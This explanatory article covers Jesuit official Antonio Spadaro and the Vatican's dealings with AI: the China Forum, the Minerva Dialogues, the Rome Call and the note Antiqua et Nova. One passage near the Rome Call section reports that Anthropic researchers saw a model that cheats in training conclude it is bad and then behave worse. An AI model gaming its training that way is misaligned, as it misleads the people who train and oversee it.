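# Antonio Spadaro and the Vatican's engagement with artificial intelligence

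## Spadaro's post and the Vatican offices that deal with AI

Antonio Spadaro is an Italian Jesuit priest, theologian and writer. He edited La Civiltà Cattolica, a Jesuit journal in Rome, from 2011 to 2023, and since January 2024 he has been an undersecretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See. The Holy See, commonly called the Vatican, is the central government of the Catholic Church and is headed by the pope.

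The Vatican cannot regulate AI companies, so it has worked by other means. For about a decade, Church officials and technologists have met privately each year in the Minerva Dialogues. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, launched a voluntary pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Two departments published a doctrinal note on human and artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on the same subject, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and set up a permanent commission. Spadaro explains and defends much of this work in public, but the record does not show that he was one of its architects. His documented part consists mostly of a series of meetings with Chinese scholars.

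### From the journal to the dicastery

Spadaro, born in Messina in 1966, joined the Jesuits after a philosophy degree and expected to spend his life as a schoolteacher. He said in the Berkley Center's *A Conversation with Antonio Spadaro, SJ, Journalist at Civiltà Cattolica Review, Rome* (2012) that he came to La Civiltà Cattolica "entirely by accident". The editors invited an article from him, liked it, and kept asking for more. In 1998 his superior moved him to the journal permanently, and he became its director in September 2011.

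The job put him close to the Vatican well before he worked for it. The Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy and diplomatic office, oversees the journal, and according to Spadaro, each issue goes by diplomatic courier to the pope's ambassadors around the world. In 2013 he interviewed the newly elected Pope Francis, a fellow Jesuit, and the interview did much to introduce Francis to readers outside Argentina. He also took the journal beyond Italian, and by the time he left it had eight foreign-language editions, including Chinese and Russian (De Carolis, 2023, *Jesuit journal "La Civiltà Cattolica" announces new leadership*).

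Before AI, Spadaro's subject was the internet. His book *Cybertheology* came out in Italian in March 2012, according to Catholic News Agency, and in English two years later. He defines cybertheology as "the intelligence of the faith in the era of the Internet", by which he means the study of what happens to religious ideas once people have formed their habits of mind online. He treats the Church's use of the web for preaching as a separate matter and leaves the web's effects on social life to sociologists. On authority, he thinks that people who assemble their own news online, without an editor, will come to treat scripture and liturgy the same way. On presence, he asked in 2012 whether a priest could say a valid Mass by Skype, if someone on a video call is present in a way that a letter-writer is not, and he left the question open. Barnaby Hughes, reviewing the book in *Church Life Journal*,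 found that it raised more questions than it answered. He also thought Spadaro too critical of comparisons between theology and open-source software, since open-source projects have authorities and traditions too. Spadaro later extended to AI his idea that the network is a place where people live. In *Magnifica e ferita*, a lecture for an audience in Rieti, Spadaro (2026) described AI as an environment that people breathe, rather than a tool they can put down like a hammer.

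Francis named Spadaro undersecretary on 14 September 2023, starting 1 January 2024. The Holy See Press Office announced the appointment in *Appointment of coadjutor archbishop of Mérida-Badajoz, Spain* (2023), which shows that he was already a consultor, or outside adviser, to the department. The bulletin calls him Antonino, as Vatican documents generally do.

A dicastery is roughly equivalent to a government ministry. A prefect leads it, with secretaries below him and undersecretaries below them. The Vatican's staff list from 2024 has Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça as prefect and two secretaries, Bishop Paul Tighe for culture and Giovanni Cesare Pagazzi for education. Spadaro is one of three undersecretaries, which makes him a senior official on the third tier. Tighe, who ranks above him on the culture side, is the one with the long record on AI.

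### Which offices took up AI, and how

Spadaro's department began work in June 2022, when a reform by Pope Francis merged the Pontifical Council for Culture with the Congregation for Catholic Education. According to the Vatican's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, its remit covers both dialogue with people in the arts, sciences and technology and Catholic schools and universities. AI fits under either heading, though the remit does not single it out. The department also coordinates seven pontifical academies, but these do not include the Academy of Sciences or the Academy for Life, two of the bodies most active on AI.

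Tighe gave the best account of how this came about in a mid-December 2021 interview for *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green 2022), when he was still secretary of the old Council for Culture. The interview is a friendly one, as Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, had worked with Tighe since 2019. Tighe traced the Vatican's interest to several sources. The Minerva Dialogues, then about six years old, first put the subject seriously before Vatican staff. Communications officials kept hearing at technology conferences that AI was the next big thing. Vatican diplomats saw it appear on the agendas of UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the UN's telecommunications and internet forums. Separately, a group of European business leaders took their worries to Francis, who knew that the Council for Culture was interested and asked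 Tighe to follow up. The Council's Centre for Digital Culture grew out of that request.

By the end of 2021 at least six offices had some hand in the matter:

| Office | What it is | Its AI work up to 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pontifical Academy of Sciences | Scientific advisory body | Conferences on big data (2015), the power and limits of AI (2016) and robotics (2019) |
| Pontifical Academy for Life | Advisory body on bioethics | Widened its scope to robotics and AI; launched the Rome Call with IBM and Microsoft |
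| Pontifical Council for Culture | Merged into Spadaro's department in 2022 | Discussed AI at its 2017 assembly; set up the Centre for Digital Culture |
| Congregation for Catholic Education | Merged into the same department | Followed AI through its work with Catholic universities |
| Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development | Department for justice, peace and development | Ran a 2019 conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", with the Council for Culture |
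| Secretariat of State | Central policy and diplomatic office | Met the issue in international organisations |

No one was coordinating the Vatican's work on AI. "The Vatican is not the most coordinated administrative unit," Tighe told Green, and he described different people doing different things. The Academy of Sciences took up the topic on its own initiative, at the urging of its scientist members, and drew eminent speakers, including Stephen Hawking, but as a consultative body it tended not to carry anything out. Tighe wanted the Secretariat of State to bring the offices together and settle on one policy that the Holy See could take into international meetings. He also thought it might be time to sketch an eventual Church statement on AI. He added that he was not talking about an encyclical, but one appeared less than five years later.

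Tighe did see an advantage in the poor coordination, since many separate initiatives perhaps let the Church reach more places. He may be right, though one would expect a diplomatic official to say this about his own colleagues. His admission that coordination is poor is easier to trust, because it reflects badly on his employer and because people outside the Vatican describe much the same thing. In Religion News Service's *Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024), the priest and philosopher Philip Larrey called Catholic attempts to influence AI policy "not a unified or organized effort" and attributed them to individuals using their networks and friendships. Francis's speeches on AI also suggest a lack of coordination, because the hosts changed each time. *AI and the Vatican*, a survey of what he said on the subject, lists addresses to a 2019 seminar run by the human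 development and culture offices, to the Academy for Life in 2020 and to the Minerva Dialogues in 2023. The departments had no standing body to link them until the commission of May 2026.

### The China Forum

The AI work that Spadaro certainly took part in began outside this structure, while he was still an editor. In September 2018, La Civiltà Cattolica and Georgetown University, the Jesuit university in Washington, launched the China Forum for Civilizational Dialogue, a series of meetings between Chinese thinkers and their counterparts elsewhere. Its first three topics were the ecological crisis, the ethics of AI, and humanities education. Spadaro spoke for the journal at the launch. The Beijing Center, a Jesuit institute, lists him as one of the Forum's organisers in *Antonio Spadaro*, its notice of a talk he gave in Beijing.

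Judging by what he said at the time, AI did not draw him to the project. In *Started in Rome the activities of the «China Forum for Civilization dialogue»*, Spadaro (2018) welcomed guests to the first public event in Rome. He borrowed Xi Jinping's image of civilisations as the colours on a palette and contrasted it with talk of a clash of civilisations. His model was Matteo Ricci, the Jesuit missionary who studied Chinese language and customs around 1600. The topic that evening was ecology. AI was on the programme as one of several global problems that might give Chinese and Western scholars a reason to talk.

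The seminar on AI took place on 4 and 5 April 2019 at Santa Clara University in California. The China Forum for Civilizational Dialogue's *Seminar on A.I. and the Human Person* (2019) lists thirteen participants. They included the philosophers Bai Tongdong of Fudan University, Peng Guoxiang of Zhejiang University and Shannon Vallor, then at Santa Clara; Li Silong, who teaches Buddhist philosophy at Peking University; the political theorist Daniel Bell; and Green, Tighe and Spadaro. They discussed what dangers and opportunities AI holds for persons and communities in Christian, Confucian and other traditions, and whether it weakens or strengthens people's capacity for self-reflection and for real relationships with family and friends. The Forum's written summary gives these questions but not the participants' answers, so Spadaro's contribution is unknown. The Council for Culture cosponsored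 the seminar, but Tighe told Green that Georgetown had organised it and called it "a somewhat informal encounter".

Seven years later the Forum returned to the theme with a symposium on 16 and 17 April 2026, which La Civiltà Cattolica hosted at Villa Malta in Rome. By then Spadaro's department was a partner, through the Centre for Digital Culture. Georgetown University's *The Human Impact of the AI Revolution* (2026) sets out the programme. Tighe opened with a conversation on how the Church is dealing with AI. The next day had four sessions, on human uniqueness, intimacy, how people and machines interact, and what Catholic social thought (papal teaching on work, property, politics and peace) can add. Bai, who was part of the 2019 group, returned. The new speakers included Yingjin Xu, also a philosopher at Fudan; Heidi Campbell, who studies religion and technology at Texas A&M; Paolo Benanti,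 a Franciscan who writes on AI ethics; and Renzo Pegoraro of the Academy for Life.

According to the Berkley Center, Georgetown's institute for religion and world affairs, participants repeatedly contrasted the dominant Western view of the person, which they saw as rationalist and individualist, with a more holistic view in Confucian and Buddhist thought. The last session found common ground between the holistic view and Catholic teaching, which also treats dependence on others as a source of dignity. That result is convenient for a Catholic host, but it gives the meetings a purpose beyond courtesy, because the Church needs to know where such overlaps are if it wants to argue about AI in terms that people outside the West accept.

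Spadaro spoke briefly at the start of the second day. He said AI raises a spiritual question as well as a technical one, because it makes people consider "what we desire to become". The programme does not list him on any of the four panels. He appears in these meetings as an organiser and host who sets the theme. He is also a member of the board of directors of Georgetown, the partner university.

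### Where his name is missing

Spadaro's part in the Vatican's own AI projects is much harder to establish. Tolentino de Mendonça and Tighe signed the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) for Spadaro's department, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández and Armando Matteo signed for the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Spadaro did not sign, but only prefects and secretaries did, and he is neither. There is also no evidence that he drafted the note. It cites a 2024 book by an AI research group at his department's Centre for Digital Culture, but he was not one of the book's four editors, who are all scholars from outside the department. When Jacobson (2026), in *To Dwell in Possibility*, asked him how such documents come about, Spadaro credited *Antiqua et Nova* to the two departments and claimed no share in it. Vatican texts rarely name their drafters, so he may still have had a minor role.

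Spadaro is not among the people known to have been involved in the Minerva Dialogues. Tighe gave Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest, much of the credit for connecting the Vatican with the technology industry. In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), Father Brendan McGuire recalled Tighe attending Minerva talks for several years. The Dicastery for Culture and Education organised the March 2023 meeting, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023), but Spadaro did not take up his post there until nine months later. No evidence has been found that he took part then or since. Because the meetings are closed, this is only weak evidence that he was absent, and he may well have attended one.

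The Rome Call came from a different office. Tighe attributed it to the Academy for Life, working with IBM and Microsoft, and mentioned Spadaro only in connection with Santa Clara. When the first signatories signed it in February 2020, Spadaro was running a journal, and his official biography from 2023 lists no position at the Academy. Any help he gave would have been informal, and no evidence of it has come to light.

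## Private talks and a public pledge: the Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call

The Vatican has dealt with AI companies mainly through the Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call, and Spadaro has no known part in either.

### How the Minerva Dialogues began

The first meeting took place in a library of the Dominicans, a Catholic order, next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva in Rome. In the same complex, in 1633, Church inquisitors forced Galileo to renounce his view that the earth goes round the sun. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, told Elias Wachtel for an April 2026 Atlantic article about the talks that he found it "a little bit weird" to walk in past portraits of inquisitors.

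Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, which draws largely on Bishop Paul Tighe's memories, Hoffman and other executives approached a French Dominican, Éric Salobir, at a conference near San Francisco in 2016 and asked how to contact the Vatican. They were interested in religious traditions generally, but the Catholic Church had a headquarters they could go to. In Wachtel's version, the Vatican issued the invitation, and Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep in California. Both accounts could be true of different moments. Tighe's is more flattering to the Church because the industry asks it for help.

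The central figure, Salobir, was a banker before he became a priest. He led Optic, a network that the Dominicans set up in 2012 to promote technology that respects human dignity. *Deliver Us From A.I.?* (Heilweil, 2019) describes Optic's private consultations, which lasted up to three days. They followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The Minerva Dialogues use the same rule.

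Although the talks are private, some participants' names have become public. Religion News Service listed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, James Manyika, who used to run the McKinsey Global Institute, and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. Kevin Scott, the Microsoft executive who arranged the company's partnership with OpenAI, has also attended. They meet with Vatican officials, theologians and Catholic philosophers, such as Meghan Sullivan of Notre Dame.

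The Wall Street Journal interviewed nearly thirty people about these contacts for a June 2025 report that also ran as Fox Business' *Pope Leo*. They recalled that the early talks were mostly about the promise of digital technology, and that later ones turned to political polarisation and then to coming breakthroughs in AI. Tighe remembers a session on how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to each patient. It struck him that in an unequal health system the same tools would help some patients greatly and leave the others further behind.

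Hoffman's sharper example comes from a discussion of whether AI could one day hand down criminal sentences. He thought it might do better than human judges once engineers had fixed the technical problems. A Catholic participant interrupted to ask whether people have "a right to be judged by humans". Hoffman was comparing judges by their results, but if defendants have a right to a human judge, neither a lower error rate nor further engineering settles the matter. One could reply that a defendant wrongly imprisoned by a human judge might gladly have given up that right. Wachtel does not report how the discussion continued or whether Hoffman changed his mind.

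### Francis's address of March 2023

On 27 March 2023 the participants had an audience with the pope. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) told them that AI could contribute a lot to humanity's future, but only if its developers stayed committed to acting ethically. He saw a consensus forming around inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability. He said going further would be hard because public debate is polarised and people do not share a view of what makes for a dignified life. He therefore proposed judging any new technology by whether it helps people respect the dignity of every man and woman, and express it more fully.

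Much of the speech was about inequality. Francis said the evidence so far suggested that digital technology had widened gaps in political and social influence as well as in wealth. He asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies accountable for what their products do to society. He also criticised a false idea of merit, in which the well-off treat good schooling and connections as personal achievements and see poverty as the fault of the poor.

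His most specific warning was about algorithms that judge people from data about their character and past conduct. He said that companies often collect such data secretly and that it can carry society's prejudices. He also objected to using a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. Engineers might in time remove much of the prejudice, but this second problem is harder to fix, because a system that predicts from someone's record has trouble allowing for a change of heart, however accurate it is on average. Near the end he retold the story of the Tower of Babel, in which people mourned when a brick fell but said nothing when a worker did.

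Francis named no company and asked for no particular commitment. The speech was gentle, given that the audience included people with the power to make such commitments.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

Salobir defends the privacy of such meetings as necessary for candour. He told Heilweil that technology executives face ethical problems all the time, get blamed when something goes wrong but get no credit when it goes well, and need somewhere to talk off the record. Religion News Service gives a more practical reason: some participants do not want to tie their companies to the Catholic brand. Both reasons sound right. A company's lawyers would object if an executive admitted in public to being frightened by its product.

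Because the Dialogues are private, outsiders have to take the participants' word for nearly everything. The meetings have no website, and no minutes have come to light. The stories that have reached the press come from a handful of people who help to run the meetings or recruit for them, and usually involve a churchman asking a good question that makes the technologists stop to think. Nobody has described a session that went badly or an executive who broke a promise. The Chatham House rule allows participants to repeat what was said without naming anyone, so the organisers could publish an anonymous summary every year.

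Even when a remark from a private meeting becomes public, outsiders can do little with it. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport repeats Sullivan's account of a closed Vatican meeting in autumn 2025, which may have been the Minerva gathering. A technology leader who was not Catholic came to morning Mass and told her he wanted to keep in touch with "what humans have always cared about". Readers cannot find out who he was or whether his company acts any differently as a result.

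Secrecy also blurs the line between advice and lobbying. Salobir now chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm. On 29 April 2026, less than a month before the Vatican published Pope Leo's encyclical, he took staff from Meta, Google and Amazon to greet the pope. They then spent hours at the French embassy with the Vatican's head of communications. This was not a Minerva meeting, and its topic was child protection, but Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026) counted it as part of "a quiet lobbying push" by the industry. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, who advises Leo and supports the talks, acknowledged to The Atlantic that companies might manipulate them. La Nación's *De Silicon Valley a Roma* (2026) reported that others in the Church worried about "pope washing", the use of a pope's moral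 authority to improve a company's image, after an Anthropic co-founder spoke at the encyclical's launch.

Privacy seems reasonable for a seminar where people try out ideas, but it is harder to defend when the same go-between brings in companies with an interest in what a papal document will contain.

### The Rome Call

The Rome Call is a public document, but it too began with an approach from industry. In early 2019 Microsoft asked Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, to meet its president, Brad Smith. Paglia told the Journal that people in his office suspected Smith of wanting "the Vatican's stamp of approval", perhaps to help sales. He took the meeting, the two men got on, and they laid the groundwork for a set of guidelines. McCormick (2020) reported in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that Microsoft then hosted the Academy's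 representatives and commented on the text while they were writing it. Microsoft therefore had some influence on a pledge it would later sign, which may partly explain why the pledge is so easy to sign.

The signing took place in Rome on 28 February 2020. Rome Call's *The call*, the project's own introduction, names five first signatories: the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has three parts:

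- **Ethics.** AI should serve and protect people and the environment and discriminate against no one, and people should know when they are dealing with a machine.
- **Education.** Schools should teach about AI across the humanities and the sciences, and older people should still have offline services while everything else moves online.
- **Rights.** Governments should put human rights at the centre of the debate and encourage new regulation, especially of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

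The Rome Call describes its approach as "algor-ethics", now usually spelled algorethics. It means building ethical principles into an algorithm from the start of its development, instead of checking for harm after release. Paolo Benanti, who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian University in Rome and advised Francis on AI, is closely involved in this work. He spoke at the Academy's 2020 conference that led to the Call, and he is now scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which has the same president as the Academy.

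### A loan decision under the six principles

The Call ends with six principles, each a line or two long. Suppose a bank's loan-approval software turns down a woman with a steady job and a short credit history.

| Principle | Wording in the Call | What the bank would have to do | What the Call leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | Explain the refusal | Whether she gets the explanation, or only bank staff or a regulator |
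| Inclusion | Consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit | Keep loans within reach of people with thin records | Whether it must lend to more of them |
| Responsibility | Designers and users "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | Have someone answer for a wrong refusal | Whether that is the bank or its software supplier, and what she can claim |
| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | Look for unfair differences between groups | Which measure of fairness to use |
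| Reliability | Systems "must be able to work reliably" | Test how well the software predicts repayment | What error rate is acceptable, and who runs the test |
| Security and privacy | Work securely and respect users' privacy | Protect her financial data | Which data it may collect in the first place |

Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, pointed out several of these gaps on the day of the signing. Some of the most effective algorithms are also among the hardest to interpret, so the words "in principle" matter a lot. Stuart Madnick of MIT made a similar point to McCormick, that nobody objects to transparency but people mean very different things by it.

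The gap is widest for impartiality. The bank could approve men and women at the same rate, or it could require the same predicted chance of repayment from every applicant. If the two groups' predicted chances differ, it usually cannot do both. People who care about fairness disagree about which to give up, and an instruction to avoid bias does not help the bank choose.

A separate passage of the Call goes further, raising a "duty of explanation" that would cover a system's purpose as well as its criteria. This could matter to the woman, because software that predicts default and software that maximises the bank's profit might refuse her for different reasons. But the signatories agreed only that it would be essential "to consider" such a duty.

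It is also unclear whether the pledge covers the bank in the example, which has not signed it. If the bank runs its own software on a signatory's servers, the signatory may not consider itself responsible for the decision. Kahn noted that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. Francis's address to the Minerva group is more demanding in this case than the Call, because a credit score is the kind of judgement from past behaviour that he warned about.

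Some of the vagueness was probably unavoidable in a text meant to suit two companies, a UN agency, a ministry and a papal academy. The website's short version of the principles is firmer in places. It requires that AI systems be "understandable to all" and that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. It also commits signatories to "follow and comply with" the principles, whereas in the 2020 document the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote them.

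### Later signatories

The list of signatories has grown steadily, mostly through ceremonies. Eight universities signed at a summit at Notre Dame, and Cisco's chief executive signed at the Vatican on 24 April 2024. The largest event was in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, when leaders of other religions joined. By the Rome Call's own count, eleven world religions were represented and there were sixteen new signatories. Benanti presented an addendum there on generative AI. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) describes it as a call for ethical governance that continues and adapts as the technology develops. Qualcomm signed on 13 June 2025 and Salesforce on 27 October 2025.

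The project's news page shows no new signatory in 2026. The Academy and its foundation have instead made agreements with the UN's University for Peace, in March, and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, one of the Hiroshima organisers, on 16 November. Most of the leading AI developers are missing. Google and OpenAI had not signed by June 2025, though Paglia hoped they would join, and Anthropic is not among the companies the Academy names.

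### Does signing commit anyone to anything?

Neither the document nor the website provides for audits, complaints, penalties or removal from the list of signatories. No evidence has come to light that anyone has checked a signatory's conduct or that any signatory has been removed. Kahn predicted in 2020 that this lack of enforcement would be criticised, and by 2026 a senior churchman was making the same criticism of ethical codes in general.

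Bishop Antonio Staglianò heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, a separate body from the one behind the Call. On 18 May 2026 he told reporters that ethical guidelines are just "a cold code of regulations" and difficult to enforce. If the Church organised such a code, he said, profit-driven technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He compared such codes to the many beautiful human rights charters that few obey. Catholic News Service reported his remarks in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He does not mention the Rome Call there, but the Call closely fits his description.

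His own remedy was a change in the human heart, founded on a Christian view of people and creation. That would be even harder to enforce than a code, though it may be sound theology. Cardinal Giuseppe Versaldi was more practical, telling the Journal that it is "not credible" for the makers of AI to regulate it and that some superior authority must. The Vatican has pressed for a binding international treaty since 2023, while a number of companies prefer voluntary guidelines. The Call is compatible with binding law, since it encourages new regulation. The danger is that a company can use its signature to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

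Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who succeeded Paglia at the Academy for Life, sees the Call differently. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he said that the Call went beyond abstract principles to "translating ethics into practice", because a company like Salesforce can design ethics into its products. Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) reports that on 25 May 2026, a week after Staglianò spoke, Pegoraro told a conference organised by his Academy and the consulting firm Deloitte that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today".

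Pegoraro has not yet backed up the claim about practice. The Salesforce announcement names no product the company would change or practice it would stop. His 2026 remark is about whether the Call's concerns are still relevant, which few people would dispute, and does not address whether the signatories have kept to the Call.

The signatories' statements give him little support. IBM presented the six principles as already part of its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, which suggests that signing required little new of it. On the first anniversary, the head of the FAO said his organisation was fully committed to the Call, and Microsoft spoke of honouring the principles. In Hiroshima, IBM cited its work in the AI Alliance, an industry group, as a way of meeting its commitments, but did not claim that the Call had led to that work. Kahn also noted Microsoft's statement that it would never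 sell facial recognition for government surveillance, but nothing connects that position to the Call.

No public evidence has been found that a signatory changed a product, refused a customer or rewrote a policy because of the Rome Call. The pledge could have had effects that never became public, for instance if an engineer used it to win an argument inside a company. But companies generally like to publicise their good deeds, and after more than six years at least one signatory would probably have offered an example if it had one.

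The clearest case of Catholic influence on an AI product came from direct, repeated talks that Tighe and Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest, held with Anthropic about its model Claude. Anthropic did not need to sign the Rome Call to have these talks. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, and credited both men among the outside contributors. McGuire later suggested teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, in which a bad act does not make someone a bad person. He hoped this would help with a problem Anthropic's researchers had seen, in which a model that cheats in training seems to conclude that it is bad and then behaves worse. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, told The Atlantic that he was considering the suggestion.

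## What Antiqua et Nova argues about human and artificial intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova*, published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, holds that AI performs tasks without thinking and that only human beings can be moral agents. This position is stricter than Father McGuire's later idea about mercy, which treats Claude as something with a character that can go right or wrong.

### Authority and sources

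Spadaro's department issued the note jointly with the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, though he did not sign it. Pope Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. His approval gives it more weight than an official's speech, but it ranks below an encyclical, which a pope issues in his own name. It makes moral judgements, some of them firm, but does not create law. The Vatican meant it especially for "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also hoped for a wider readership.

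The authority of *Antiqua et Nova* is also uneven. Much of what it says about human beings comes from the Bible, Church councils and the Catechism, which carry their own authority for Catholics. Its description of machine learning rests on the drafters' understanding of the technology in 2024. A Catholic could think that description is wrong without rejecting any doctrine.

Most of the footnotes on AI cite Francis, and seven of them cite his 2023 address to the Minerva Dialogues. Paragraph 42 draws on the address to make human dignity the test for any new technology. Paragraph 94 quotes at length its warning about algorithms that judge people by their past, and applies it to "social scoring". Antiqua et Nova also cites the address to support its rule that people, not machines, must decide on medical treatment. The address was given to a closed meeting and entered Church teaching in under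 two years. This does not show that the technologists influenced the document, because the words are the pope's and outsiders cannot tell how far the discussions shaped them.

The Rome Call had less visible influence on Antiqua et Nova, whose main text never mentions the Call or algorethics. The document cites the address Francis prepared for the Pontifical Academy for Life's assembly on the day of the signing, but for other points, such as his phrase "epochal change". A footnote to paragraph 46 may reflect the Call's influence. It quotes the six agreed values that Francis listed in the Minerva address, five of which are also among the Call's principles, though such lists were common by 2023.

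### From intelligence to responsibility

Antiqua et Nova starts its argument from the word "intelligence". The computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, defined the problem as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. Both definitions are functional, meaning that they consider the responses a system produces, "regardless of how those responses are generated". Antiqua et Nova accepts that AI has sophisticated abilities in this sense but denies that it can think.

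*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence much more broadly. It takes from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between *ratio*, reasoning step by step to a conclusion, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth that reasoning has to start from. People have both, and their body and soul form a single nature, so they learn from an illness or a reconciliation as well as from information. They also learn with and through each other, and they want to know what is true even when it is of no use to them. According to the document, this desire leads finally to God. Its examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say.

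*Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it, because AI has no body or childhood and learns from records of people's experience. It also warns, as a moral reason for the distinction, that if people equate intelligence with performance, they may start to value each other by performance, at the expense of the unborn, the unconscious and old people who are suffering. This concern about consequences does not show that machines cannot think, but the moral argument may not need that claim. If human dignity does not depend on abilities, as the document insists, then a machine with every human ability would not diminish that dignity.

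Antiqua et Nova argues that only people can be moral agents, who act freely, listen to conscience and accept the consequences. Following Francis, it says that a machine can "choose" between options using fixed criteria or statistics, but that only human beings can decide. Responsibility therefore stays with people, including those who design a system, run it or act on its results. The document acknowledges that deep neural networks make it hard to trace who is to blame. It calls for accountability at every stage but doesn't say how to arrange it.

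*Antiqua et Nova* welcomes AI as a help in diagnosis, but paragraph 74 says that decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person". If software reads a chest scan, reports a probable tumour and recommends surgery, the doctor may use the report, but she has to weigh the recommendation herself and get the patient's informed consent. If she operates and finds no tumour, she cannot put the whole blame on the software, although its makers and the hospital may share the responsibility. The hospital would also be wrong to leave the patient to deal only with a machine, or to use software to ration surgery mainly by cost.

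This is sensible advice while the software is about as good as the doctor. It is harder to follow if the software is clearly better, because a doctor who often overrules the software may harm patients, while one who accepts every recommendation has decided only in name. *Antiqua et Nova* warns against depending too much on AI but does not say when reliance becomes delegation. The word "never" also needs some interpretation. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone approving it at that moment, and presumably the Vatican would say that the cardiologist decided on the treatment beforehand. A hospital could say the same about far more capable software.

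### Could any evidence count against it?

Footnote 10 considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Even if an AGI seemed truly intelligent, the Vatican says, "it would still remain functional in nature". No exam result, conversation or discovery by an AI could therefore count against this thesis. That is not a fault in itself, since claims about what thinking is need not depend on test results. But the thesis then needs an argument other than a list of things AI cannot yet do. Antiqua et Nova does not keep claims about AI's current limits separate from claims about the nature of thought. It says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", a limit that a better model might overcome, and elsewhere that human thought by its very nature "eludes programming".

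Antiqua et Nova's description of the technology is now dated. It mostly discusses "narrow" systems, each with a limited job such as translating or predicting a storm's path, and treats artificial general intelligence as something researchers hope for. Early in 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that large language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, reporting for the university, says they looked for breadth across fields and depth within them. They cited gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. They did not require perfection, which no human has, or a body. Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being thought less intelligent.

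The Hawking example does not fully answer the Vatican's argument, which is about how a mind forms, not whether it can move a hand. Hawking had a body and a lifetime of experience in it. But the "narrow" label no longer fits the leading models, which affects the practical advice more than it affects footnote 10. In paragraph 110, *Antiqua et Nova* tells people to evaluate individual applications of AI in particular contexts. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its applications, so users must do more of the evaluation, though they usually know least about how the model works.

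The philosopher Edward Feser wrote *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) in reply to the San Diego group, but his argument also supports the Vatican's position. He argues that defining intelligence by performance is like defining gold as a yellowish metal, a definition that pyrite also meets. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so better output is only better imitation. *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025) makes the related argument that a language model may pick up a sound rule of inference from billions of pages but has no insight into truth. Such insight is close to what Aquinas meant by *intellectus*.

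Feser is right that a definition should separate the real thing from a copy, but the comparison with magic is weaker. Magicians know how their tricks work, whereas Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego four, says that researchers do not understand why language models succeed. Nerve cells also respond to physical signals and not to meanings, so unless something else explains human understanding, Feser's argument seems to imply that brains cannot understand either.

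Tommaso Scandroglio (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale senz'anima, la Nota della Santa Sede*, holds that the soul separates humans from machines, and he thinks the drafters should have said so openly. He argues that nobody has ever seen a perfect circle, yet people have the concept, so some of their knowledge must come from beyond the senses. People can also fast, which he takes to show that they are not governed by physical laws alone. He concludes that a machine, being only matter, will never abstract, choose freely or know itself. Many philosophers would dispute both proofs, but footnote 10 needs a premise like this. The Vatican says that free will and the intellect's capacity for transcendence belong to the soul, but it never turns this into an explicit argument about machines, perhaps because it also wanted to reach readers who do not believe in souls.

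### If humans have souls, could a machine?

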